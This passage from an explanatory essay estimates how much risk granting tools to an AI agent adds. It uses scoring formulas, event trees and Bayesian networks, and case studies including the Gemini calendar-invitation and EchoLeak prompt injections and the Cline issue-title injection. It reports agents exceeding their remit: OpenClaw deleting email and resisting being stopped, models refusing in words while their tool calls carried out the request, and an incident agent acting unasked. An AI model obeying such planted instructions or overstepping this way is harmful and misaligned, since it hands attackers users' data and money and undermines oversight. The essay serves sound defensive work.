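F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy scores 1 if the agent can act in live or critical systems without a person's approval. Tools score 0 if they can only read, 0.5 if they can also write within narrow limits, and 1 if they are broad and powerful. The other factors include long-term memory, work with other agents, and the ability to take on different identities. T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

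Suppose the office assistant has a flaw with a base score of 5.0, a working demonstration and weak safeguards. While the assistant can only read, its factors add up to 3. A broad payment tool that works without approval raises the total to 5:

- **Before:** 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 6.5, which is medium severity.
- **After:** 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.4, which is high severity.

If the base score were 9.0, the same grant would raise the total only from 9.3 to 9.5. The formula multiplies the agent's factors by the room left on the scale, so it has a version of the "already vulnerable" argument built in. The worse the original flaw, the less a new power can add, whether or not that is true of the firm's losses. (The payment tool might also raise the base score itself, since OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent's tools can reach. In that case the tool counts twice.)

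AIVSS gives an odd result for one of OWASP's own examples, in which an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a base score of 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1, even though the assistant scores 0 for tools. When the increase is this large, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. But this assistant has no tools to remove, and removing all its autonomy would lower the score only to 6.7.

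OWASP warns that the scores rank flaws but don't measure how far apart they are, and that nobody should average them or compare decimals within a severity band. The formula is also new. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the base score with the agent's factors. In one calculation, this reduced a flaw's score from 8.9 to 6.3. Under version 0.8, the score would start at 8.9, and only credit for safeguards could lower it. I would not base any decision about the payment tool on either number, but the ten factors are a useful checklist.

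### Time, reversal and the number of systems

The manager could instead estimate severity in pounds:

h = N × r × t × (1 − b)

where N is the number of systems that fail together, r is the loss per system per hour, t is the number of hours until someone stops it, and b is the share of the loss that the victims can recover. This assumes that losses build up steadily, which a single large payment would not.

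Say an attacker gets the assistant to pay false invoices at £2,000 an hour. If the manager notices after three hours and the bank recovers half of the money, the firm loses £3,000. If the attacker uses the same flaw overnight for 15 hours and the bank recovers nothing, the firm loses £30,000. If the assistant's supplier has 1,000 customers and each loses £3,000, the total is £3 million.

Speed matters partly because stopping an agent can be harder than it sounds. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, wrote that when OpenClaw began deleting her email, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Krebs on Security.

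### From the car radio to the brakes

Car makers connected their vehicles' entertainment and telephone units to the internal networks that carry commands to the engine and brakes. Without that connection, a compromised radio could play the wrong station or perhaps record a conversation, but could not affect how the car drove.

In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They plugged a computer into a car's diagnostic port and found that they could stop the engine, or disable the brakes while the driver pressed the pedal. An obvious and fairly good objection was that cars were "already vulnerable", since anyone who can get inside a car to reach that port can also cut the brake lines.

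In their 2011 paper, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, the researchers accepted that critics had been right to call the need for physical access unrealistic, and looked for ways in that did not require it. They found several, including a doctored music CD, Bluetooth and the car's mobile phone connection, and from there could reach the car's other systems. The brake lines were still as easy to cut as before, but that no longer made the new weakness unimportant, because someone far away could not cut them.

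In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did something similar to an unmodified Jeep Cherokee. They broke into its entertainment unit over the mobile network, which let them change the radio and air conditioning and track the car's location. The unit also contained a chip connected to the car's internal network. After rewriting that chip's software, they could send commands to the parts that controlled the car's movement. They disabled the transmission while a journalist was driving on a highway, and showed in a car park that they could disable the brakes at low speed.

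Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and said it knew of no injuries or accidents from such an attack. The university studies and the Jeep case were demonstrations, but they are still strong evidence of how severe an attack could be, because they showed that the commands worked.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's calendar and, through Google Home, operate household devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then to act.

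An invitation like this could get Gemini to delete one of the user's events using only the calendar connection. The researchers rated that risk as medium, since the user could easily put the event back. Another invitation got Gemini to open the windows through its connection to Google Home, a risk they rated as critical. Others got it to turn on the boiler and the lights.

Google had tried to prevent this by stopping the part of Gemini that handled the calendar from calling the part that handled the home. But the calendar part passed its output, including the instructions, to a central model that could call both. A reviewer who checked only for direct links between the two parts would have missed this route.

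Nassi and colleagues rated each attack by combining a likelihood score with an impact score. All these attacks started with an invitation and needed the same skill and equipment, so they got the same likelihood score. The difference between a medium and a critical rating therefore came entirely from what Gemini could do next, which is what the manager wants to know about a new tool. The ratings themselves are less certain. Opening the windows was rated critical because someone might photograph the resident through them, and it would have been rated one step lower if burglary had been the only concern.

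The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so nobody outside the team was harmed. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and before they published, Google added checks, including asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

The researchers also estimated how far a set of five safeguards would reduce the risk. The windows fell from critical to medium, and deleting events fell from medium to very low. The estimate assumes that an attacker would now need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors and months of work. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, the six parts of the likelihood score then average

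(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/6 = 1.17

An attack counts as unlikely if its average is below 1.2, so this one only just qualifies. If a computing graduate could do what the researchers thought required a specialist with a doctorate, the average would rise to 1.33 and the risk rating for the windows would return to high. Since AI is making such expertise easier to get, I would treat the lower rating as optimistic. Even if it is right, connecting the windows still leaves more risk than the calendar alone.

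### One email to Copilot

In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft had connected Copilot to an employee's files and to a mailbox that could receive messages from strangers. Copilot's answers also appeared in a window that loaded images automatically. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how these connections worked together.

Without Copilot, an email from a stranger sat in the mailbox until a person read it. Once the firm used Copilot, the stranger could not query it without a login, but could email an employee instructions disguised as normal business text. When the employee later asked Copilot about a project, it might retrieve the email along with the firm's own documents, then include in its answer an image whose web address contained confidential information from those documents. Loading the image sent that information to the attacker.

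Data could leave Copilot through the display of its answers. Copilot could not send email, so a manager who checked its tools for a way to send data out would probably have decided that it lacked the third property of the lethal trifecta. For the office assistant, this means checking where its answers appear as well as which tools it has.

An earlier stage of the attack used a link instead of an image, so the employee had to click on it. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, requiring a click lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2 if everything else stays the same. Automatic image loading is a small convenience that few people would think of as a power granted to an agent, but here it added 1.1 points, as many as the change of scope did.

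This was also only a demonstration. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the flaw could have done damage in many places at once. But Microsoft could fix it for all of them on its own servers, without customers having to install anything.

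### Stolen keys to hundreds of customers

Drift, a chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on firms' websites. Many firms had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so it could look up and save details. Each connection used a token, a digital key that lets one service access another without a password.

Drift held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, and in August 2025 thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from those accounts over about ten days. Google's security researchers said the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. The thieves searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have opened more systems. Without the connection to Salesforce, a thief who broke into Drift could have taken only what Drift itself stored, such as conversations with website visitors.

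Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, all of which sell security services, were among the firms that confirmed losing data. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which stopped further theft by this route but could not recover the data already stolen. In the formula for severity, N was in the hundreds, t was about ten days, and b was close to zero.

The thieves had the keys, so they did not need to trick an AI model, and a better model would not have helped. The same would be true of the office assistant if its supplier stored the key to the firm's bank account and thieves got it.

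Okta, which provides login services, had the same kind of connection with the same supplier as the victims. It reported that someone had also tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is good evidence that restricting a connection can prevent most of the harm even after a token is stolen from the supplier.

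### OpenClaw in 2026

People connect OpenClaw to their email, chat programs and other accounts, and it keeps the credentials for all of them in one configuration file. Some owners also left its administration page open to the internet by mistake.

An exposed page of this kind would reveal little except settings if the program had no accounts attached. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned on Twitter/X that OpenClaw's page could reveal every credential the agent used, according to Krebs on Security. An intruder could then read months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change or hide what the agent showed its owner. Controlling what the owner sees makes the other harms worse, because owners who rely on the agent for their messages may take much longer to notice a theft.

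O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed pages in a quick search. The thefts he described were hypothetical examples of what an intruder could do with those pages.

Another incident did affect other people's computers. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up an agent to sort the problem reports that users submitted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by submitting a report. Without the agent, a hostile title would have been only a strange sentence for someone to delete, but the agent could act on it. In January 2026 an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update.

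The update installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on thousands of computers whose owners had not agreed to it. That access could have led to much worse than an unwanted program. The owners had not given their own agents any new power, so reviewing those agents' permissions would not have revealed a problem. The dangerous connection was at their supplier, between a public form and an agent that could run commands. The attack also depended on the other weaknesses, so that connection was not solely to blame for the harm.

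### Agents that review untrusted code

Before using free software from a stranger, a programmer might ask an AI agent to check it for security problems. This connects the stranger's text to an agent that can run commands on the programmer's computer. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, tested how this could go wrong, using agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

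Malicious code cannot do anything if a person or a simple scanner reads it without running it. In a research demonstration, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now hid instructions in material that AI agents were given to review, and the agents ran their code on the user's machine. The agents' built-in safeguards did not stop this.

How much risk the agent adds depends on what the programmer would have done without it. Someone who would have installed the software without checking it would have run the malicious code anyway, so the agent adds little risk and will sometimes catch a problem. But a programmer who would have read the code carefully and rejected it goes from no harm to a full compromise. The "already vulnerable" argument therefore holds only for careless programmers, and careful ones are probably more likely to ask for a security review.

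AI Now concludes that nobody can fix the problem within the model, and that agents are unfit for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. That is a lot to conclude from one kind of attack. A programmer could run the review on a separate machine with no passwords or access to anything valuable, so an attacker would gain little by taking it over. But AI Now's narrower advice seems sound. It recommends against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also doubts that requiring human approval will help once people are tired of being asked.

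### A water plant that was already exposed

A new connection might have added little risk at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. Staff could already operate its control computers through a common remote-access program, and the computers shared one password for it. Anyone with that password could change the amount of chemicals in the water.

On 5 February 2021 an operator saw the cursor moving on the screen. The setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rose from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back immediately, and the water supply was unaffected. The local sheriff announced that someone had broken in, and news outlets around the world reported it as an example of how easily hackers could poison a town.

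The best-known reported attack on an American water plant may have been an accident. In 2023 the former city manager said that an employee's mistake had probably caused the incident. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started it.

If the plant had given an AI agent control of the lye setting, an attacker with the shared password would have gained nothing new, because they could already change that setting. This is about the strongest case for the "already vulnerable" argument, but it doesn't cover attackers who lacked the password and could send the agent a misleading message. It also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, which matter more if the incident was an accident.

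The agent might also have removed the safeguard that worked, a person watching the screen. In an invented example from OWASP, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent at a water plant, which then shuts off a city's water by itself. The flaw scores 6.9 under CVSS and 9.2 under AIVSS. I don't put much weight on the exact numbers, but the example shows what Oldsmar would have lost if the agent had replaced the operator. If the agent had worked under the same operator, with the same alarms and a fixed limit on the dose, the added risk could have been small.

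### Which cases hold the flaw constant

Apart from Oldsmar, these cases are on the list because they went badly or because a researcher made them go badly. If 999 of every 1,000 firms that connected a chatbot to their customer records had no trouble, the list would look the same. The manager therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a compromise is, or how much harm an average connection does.

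A case can provide evidence about the difference between h and h′ only if it compares compromises that involve the same flaw but different connections. Otherwise the harm might be greater because the flaw was worse, the attacker more skilled or the victim richer. Few of the cases meet this test.

| Case | Same flaw with and without the connection? | Harm outside a test? |
|---|---|---|
| University car studies | No. The 2011 study changed the way in | None known |
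| Jeep | Yes, in a single car | None known |
| Gemini | Nearly. The route was the same but the hidden instructions differed | None known |
| EchoLeak | Only on paper, by changing one rating in the score | None known |
| Salesloft Drift | Partly. Okta restricted the connection but did not remove it | Yes |
| OpenClaw's exposed pages | No | Exposure, but no documented theft |
| Cline | No | Yes |
| AI Now's test | No | None known |
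| Oldsmar | No | None |

The Jeep case is the cleanest comparison because the same break-in let Miller and Valasek control the radio before they rewrote the chip, and the transmission afterwards. The Gemini study is the closest to the manager's problem because it involves an AI assistant, hidden instructions and tools with different powers, but the researchers judged the severity themselves and had no losses to measure.

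Drift is the only case with both real harm and something like a comparison group. The comparison is imperfect because Okta is a security company and may have differed from the victims in other ways, although it said that the address restriction stopped the attempt. Cline also did real harm, but there is no comparison case in which the agent could read the reports but not act on them. The OpenClaw laboratory study discussed earlier does not provide one, because it varied the number of agents and not the accounts they could reach.

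The manager could make a better comparison in the office than most of these cases allow, using a test copy of the assistant, a set of planted emails, and a dummy bank account. The manager would run the same emails through the assistant with the payment tool off and then on, and compare the worst results. If the worst result is a misleading summary without the tool and an £8,000 payment to a stranger with it, the difference is how much worse the tool makes that trick, assuming nobody stops the payment or recovers the money. The test would not show how often a real attacker would try the trick.

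## Turning the parts into an estimate and a decision

The office manager can now combine the baseline, the attacks, the assistant's own errors and the harm from each event into one sum for each tool. All the figures for the office are invented, including those from earlier examples, and a real firm would have to use its own.

### Three tools in one sum

The tools take over answering the mail, paying the invoices and letting visitors in. Staff do these jobs now, so the baseline is what the firm loses when people do them. Some losses would happen either way, such as thefts by people who follow an employee through the door, so they cancel out in the comparison.

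The yearly marginal loss is

(a × s × L) + (n × e × h) − B

where a is the number of attempts by attackers in a year, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the average loss when it does. The second term is the earlier formula for the assistant's own mistakes, except that e now leaves out any that someone catches in time. B is the baseline loss.

| Input (all invented) | Send mail | Pay invoices | Unlock doors |
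|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 60 | 70 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2.5% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Average loss from a successful attack | £1,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| **Expected loss from attacks** | £1,500 | £3,500 | £500 |
| Actions a year | 10,000 | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Share that go wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Average loss from a mistake | £100 | £200 | £100 |
| **Expected loss from mistakes** | £1,000 | £1,500 | £200 |
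| Baseline loss when staff do the job | £500 | £4,000 | £400 |
| **Marginal loss** | +£2,000 | +£1,000 | +£300 |

In this example, an assistant that pays invoices loses £5,000 a year and one that sends mail loses £2,500. Sending mail still has the higher marginal loss, because staff rarely send a harmful message, whereas the clerk who pays invoices already loses £4,000 a year to fake invoices and mistakes.

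### Where the chance of success comes from

The 1% for payments comes from an event tree, a diagram that starts with one event and branches wherever things could go either way. Here the starting event is an email with hidden instructions to pay a supplier's next invoice into a new bank account. Three things then have to happen:

1. The email gets past the spam filter (50%).
2. The model obeys the instructions (5%).
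3. The payment system accepts the new account (40%). It emails the firm to ask for confirmation, which stops most false changes because nobody replies.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1%. Each chance has to be conditional on the steps before it. An email that passes the filter may also be better than average at fooling the model, so a manager who tested the model on ordinary spam would underestimate the chance at the second step.

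The probability of the third step depends on which other tools the assistant has. If it can already send mail, it may answer the confirmation request itself. Suppose this raises the probability from 40% to 80%. Thefts through the payment tool then cost £7,000 a year instead of £3,500, and the tool's marginal loss rises from £1,000 to £4,500. Together the two tools add £6,500, not the £3,000 implied by the table. The manager could remove most of the extra £3,500 by having staff confirm new accounts by telephone.

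Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to apply this kind of analysis to a whole system. They list the events that could start an accident, trace the paths from each one to harm, and estimate how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of events that could damage a reactor core.

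Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and circuit breakers, but a language model has no such parts and may fail in a way nobody anticipated. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a systematic list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces paths from there to harm. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

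Bands suit risks that nobody can measure precisely, but they work less well for marginal risk. A band from £1,000 to £10,000 contains both the assistant's £5,000 and the clerk's £4,000, so it hides the difference between them. Of the three tools, only mail moves up a band, from £500 to £2,500. Inputs this rough may not support much finer distinctions.

### The input that decides the ranking

The chance that the model obeys a hidden instruction affects all three tools, and the manager is unlikely to know it well. These are the marginal losses when that chance changes and everything else stays the same:

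| Chance that the model obeys | Send mail | Pay invoices | Unlock doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +£800 | −£1,800 | −£100 |
| 3% | +£1,400 | −£400 | +£100 |
| 5% | +£2,000 | +£1,000 | +£300 |
| 10% | +£3,500 | +£4,500 | +£800 |
| 15% | +£5,000 | +£8,000 | +£1,300 |

Below about 3.8%, the payment tool adds the least risk of the three, and below 3.6% it is safer than the clerk. Above 7.5% it adds the most. The rise is probably larger than the table shows, because a model that is easier to fool would also attract more attempts.

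The clerk's losses matter nearly as much. If the clerk loses less than £3,000 a year instead of £4,000, payments become the riskiest tool even at 5%. If the clerk loses more than £4,700, payments become the safest. The manager can look for this figure in the firm's accounts, which is much easier than predicting what attackers will do.

Other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose there are between 20 and 200 attempts a year, the model obeys between 1% and 15% of the time, and a theft costs between £2,000 and £10,000. Taking every low figure gives a yearly loss from payment thefts of £80, and taking every high figure gives £60,000. Both totals are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation draws each input at random from its range, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times to show which totals are common and which are rare.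 The simulation is only as good as the ranges, and it goes wrong if it draws inputs separately when they actually rise and fall together.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Where data are missing, it recommends structured interviews with experts, including a check on their calibration. For example, the manager could ask a bank's fraud specialist questions with known answers and request ranges that should contain the right answer nine times in ten. If the ranges contain it only five times in ten, the manager should widen the specialist's other ranges.

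### What safeguards take off

Suppose the manager sets a hard limit on each tool, enforced by software that the assistant cannot change:

- **Mail:** The assistant can send only to addresses that staff have written to before, and saves everything else as a draft. This cuts the loss from attacks from £1,500 to £300 and from mistakes from £1,000 to £800.
- **Payments:** Until a member of staff has confirmed a bank account by telephone, the system allows at most £1,000 per payment and £2,000 a day in total to such accounts. The average theft falls from £5,000 to £1,500. Mistakes still cost £1,500, because most of them involve suppliers the firm already knows.
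- **Doors:** The assistant can open only the front door, and only in office hours. Losses from attacks fall to £150 and from mistakes to £100.

The firm could put the same payment limit on the clerk, so crediting the limit only to the assistant would make the assistant look better for a reason unrelated to AI. With the limit on both, the clerk's losses fall from £4,000 to £1,900 and the assistant's from £5,000 to £2,550, so the marginal loss is £650. The other two baselines stay the same, because staff have to write to new people and the receptionist already works only at the front door in office hours.

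The manager could also have a person approve each action. The share of bad actions that approval stops is

share of requests the person reads × share of bad ones the person spots when reading

Someone who reads 90% of requests and spots 80% of the bad ones they read stops 72% of all bad requests. If that person gets used to clicking "approve" and reads only 30%, the figure falls to 24%. Such a drop is easy to imagine, since users of the coding agent approved 93% of requests.

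| Safeguards | Send mail | Pay invoices | Unlock doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +£2,000 | +£1,000 | +£300 |
| Hard limits | +£600 | +£650 | −£150 |
| Hard limits, and approval by someone who reads 30% | +£340 | +£40 | −£210 |
| Hard limits, and approval by someone who reads 90% | −£190 | −£1,190 | −£330 |

These figures leave out the approver's time. They also depend on the table's weakest assumption, which is that approval works equally well whatever else has gone wrong.

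Suppose the approver reads only the assistant's description of the invoice. An email that has fooled the assistant may then fool the approver too, since the assistant writes "usual monthly bill" and the approver has no reason to doubt it. If approval still stops 72% of mistakes but only 10% of thefts, the payment tool's marginal loss is −£540 instead of −£1,190. The approver needs to see the original invoice and the bank details on file.

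For any two safeguards,

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If a filter and a second AI model each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 1%. But if half of the attacks that get past the filter also get past the second model, the actual rate is 5%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, it is 10%, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

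The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. But several copies of one model could easily miss the same email. A payment limit doesn't have that weakness, because the payment system doesn't read the email.

Claire Lebarz, chief technology officer of the freelancing platform Malt, told TechInformed that the danger usually lies in the details an agent passes to a tool, not in its choice of tool. For payments, those details are the amount and the account number, and an approver who sees only "pay supplier" can't check either.

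### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect which. Each fact has a table of its probabilities under every combination of the facts that affect it. When someone learns one fact, the network updates the probabilities of the others. It can also represent a weakness that two safeguards share as a single fact with an arrow to each safeguard.

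Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to judge when AI makes the risk from cyber attacks intolerable. Benchmarks, attacks by hired testers and other evaluations would supply many of the probabilities, and analysts could revise them as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, which they break down into measurable variables.

A tiny network shows how this could help the manager. Suppose the model is either robust, obeying 2% of hidden instructions, or weak, obeying 10%. The manager thinks there is a 37.5% chance that it is weak, which gives the average of 5% used so far. The manager then sends the assistant 50 test emails with hidden instructions, and it obeys none.

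A robust model would pass that test 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and a weak one 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰). By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance that the model is weak to 0.8%. The average chance that it obeys falls to about 2.1%, and the payment tool goes from costing £1,000 a year to saving about £1,050.

But the manager may not be good at writing attacks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test emails are too clumsy to fool even a weak model. With that possibility added to the network, the chance that the model is weak falls only to 31%, the average is about 4.5%, and the payment tool still adds about £620. The manager would learn more from hiring a skilled attacker to write the emails than from sending another 50 of their own.

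The test should also count the assistant's actions, because its replies can be misleading. According to TechInformed, *Mind the GAP* tested six leading models and found that some refused a harmful request in words while their tool calls carried it out.

The main drawback of these networks is the number of probabilities they need. A fact that depends on three yes-or-no facts needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Nobody will measure all of those, so experts have to guess many of them or simplify the diagram.

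### A budget for all the grants

The rule about single grants that let ten small ones add up to a 14% yearly chance of serious loss failed because nobody set a limit on the total. A risk budget does. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm and divide a total budget B among three parts of an AI system:

R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models) ≤ B

They note that external tools could be further parts, with extra terms for the way parts interact. For the office, the condition would be

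R(mail) + R(payments) + R(doors) + interactions ≤ B

Suppose the firm accepts at most £4,000 a year in added losses. Without safeguards, the three tools add £2,000, £1,000 and £300 individually, and the interaction between mail and payments adds another £3,500. The total is £6,800, which is more than the firm accepts. Without counting the interaction, the total would appear to be £700 under the maximum. The manager can confirm new accounts by telephone, set the hard limits, or leave out a tool.

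Banerjee and Raju's condition applies to the sum, so one part can exceed its share if another stays below its own. That is reasonable when the firm is risking its own money. It is harder to defend when lower losses from fake invoices offset a greater chance of leaking customers' records. The manager could set a separate limit for harm to other people.

Their proposal would also keep updating the estimates from the system's behaviour, and restrict the parts that seem to be causing trouble. But someone still has to put a value on each kind of harm and choose B. Each of the methods leaves gaps of this sort for judgement to fill:

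| Method | Data the firm can collect | What usually needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | Spam filter records, tests of the model, rejected payments | How many attackers will try, and branches nobody has seen |
| Bayesian network | The same, plus evidence of how one fact affects another | Most combinations of facts, and how realistic the tests are |
| Risk budget | Losses and near misses for each tool | The cap, the value of each harm, and the interactions |

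### Three ways to decide

The simplest rule for turning an estimate of loss into a decision is to grant a tool if its benefit exceeds its marginal loss. Suppose an hour of staff time is worth £20, and the tools save 200 hours on mail, 300 on invoices and 50 on visitors.

| | Send mail | Pay invoices | Unlock doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | £4,000 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| Marginal loss with hard limits | +£600 | +£650 | −£150 |
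| Net benefit | £3,400 | £5,350 | £1,150 |
| Largest likely single loss, no limits | £250,000 | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Largest likely single loss, hard limits | £60,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 |

By this rule the firm should grant all three. The rule can also show that a safeguard costs more than it saves. If careful approval takes a minute per invoice, approving all 7,500 takes 125 hours, worth £2,500, and prevents about £1,840 of losses. It would be better to approve only the 300 payments a year that go to new or changed accounts, which at three minutes each costs £300 and prevents about £760 of theft, assuming that every theft uses such an account. A person is also more likely to keep reading the requests if there is one a day than if there are 30.

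An average can hide a loss that would close the business, so a second rule caps the worst-case loss. If the firm could not survive losing more than £50,000 at once, only the door tool passes when the tools have no limits. With limits, the payments tool passes too, but the mail tool still fails because the agent could send one customer's records to another.

But this rule, applied strictly, would also forbid staff to send mail, since an employee can already send the whole customer list to a stranger. The tool can make a £250,000 loss more likely, even though it arguably doesn't raise the maximum the firm could already lose. A cap on the yearly chance of losing more than £50,000 therefore makes more sense. If one in 1,000 successful mail attacks caused a loss that large, the 1.5 attacks a year would add 0.15 percentage points to that chance.

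Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they looked at, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. They think AI should do the same but point out that nobody can yet give firm guarantees about how a model will behave. The office can partly avoid this problem by having the payment system guarantee a limit. It can then use expected loss to judge whatever the limit still allows.

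The third rule is to grant a power in steps and review each one. The assistant might first prepare payments for the clerk to send, then pay small invoices from known suppliers, and later pay larger ones. This limits the damage while the manager learns how reliable the assistant is. The firm pays about 625 invoices a month, so a month without a mistake is good evidence only that the error rate is below about one in 200, while the estimate assumed one in 1,000. Checking the assumed rate would take around 3,000 invoices without a mistake, or nearly five months.

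The trial provides even less evidence about theft. If 0.7 thefts are expected a year, the chance of seeing none in the first three months is 84%. If the real rate were four times as high, the chance of seeing none would still be 50%. The manager should set the later limits by what the firm can afford to lose, and treat a good trial mainly as evidence about mistakes.

### What official guidance asks for

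The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, gradually increasing access and autonomy, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or withdraw them after failures. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies also want organisations to put reversibility and containing damage ahead of efficiency gains.

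They warn that studying each component separately is not enough, and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding ways a control action could be unsafe, such as coming too late or when it should not come at all. An analyst applying it to the office would ask what happens if the assistant pays before the bank details have been confirmed. The analyst would probably find the problem with the confirmation email without needing any probabilities.

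The guidance is less helpful on when to stop granting powers. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but does not give a figure for low risk. Paying invoices arguably fails that test whatever the limits, while opening a door for a registered visitor might pass. A manager who followed this advice strictly would reject the tool with the largest net benefit in the example.

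Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, published its own shorter advice in May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC advises organisations to begin with tightly bounded pilots and to ask whether they need AI for the job at all. DIGIT reports that, under the same guidance, an agent isn't ready if its owners can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC added interim advice on isolating agents and controlling their access. Formal guidance was still in development then, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

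Companies that build agents give similar advice. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes in *Zero risk isn't the job* how the company reviews its own agents. Reviewers ask what untrusted content an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how far damage could spread, and whether anyone can see what it does. The company then usually gives a new agent to a small group, monitors the records of its activity and expands access. For an agent that handles email and reads web search results, Clinton recommends allowing only drafts, which a person reviews before they are sent.

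His own example suggests that an agent can pose risks specific to agents even if it reads no untrusted content, although he says the risk in that case is near zero. Anthropic had an agent that helped staff respond to security incidents and read only internal material. In November 2025 the company replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5, and left its tools, permissions and instructions the same. During an incident, the agent found the cause and, without being asked, got another agent to write a repair. A person reviewed the code before it went live, so nothing bad happened. But the agent had found a new use for its permission to send messages, and no attacker was involved. This is another reason to repeat the assessment whenever the supplier replaces the model.

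### Access to tools in the EU code of practice

Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure, as a possible source of systemic risk. Systemic risk means risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society.

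Giving a model a new tool can require a new risk assessment. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been materially undermined, and the code lists access to additional tools as one change that could do this. If the company makes such a change deliberately and plans to release it, it must finish the new assessment first. Tests should also give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in use.

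This is close to a duty to assess marginal risk, but only for changes that matter at a very large scale. A developer that gave every customer's assistant the power to make payments might trigger it, but one office connecting a model to its bank account would not. Tool use can also help determine which models face these duties, since the European Commission says it can be decisive when officials judge whether a model poses systemic risk.

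Under the code, companies have to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can use words such as "moderate", a grid of categories or a numerical range. They also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that safeguards fail or that tests understate what a model can do.

### Whether to use numbers at all

A good argument against estimates like the one for the office is that somebody made up the inputs, and a table of figures in pounds makes them look like measurements. A salesperson who wants the payment tool approved can lower one probability from 5% to 3%, and the estimate changes from the tool costing the firm £1,000 a year to saving it £400.

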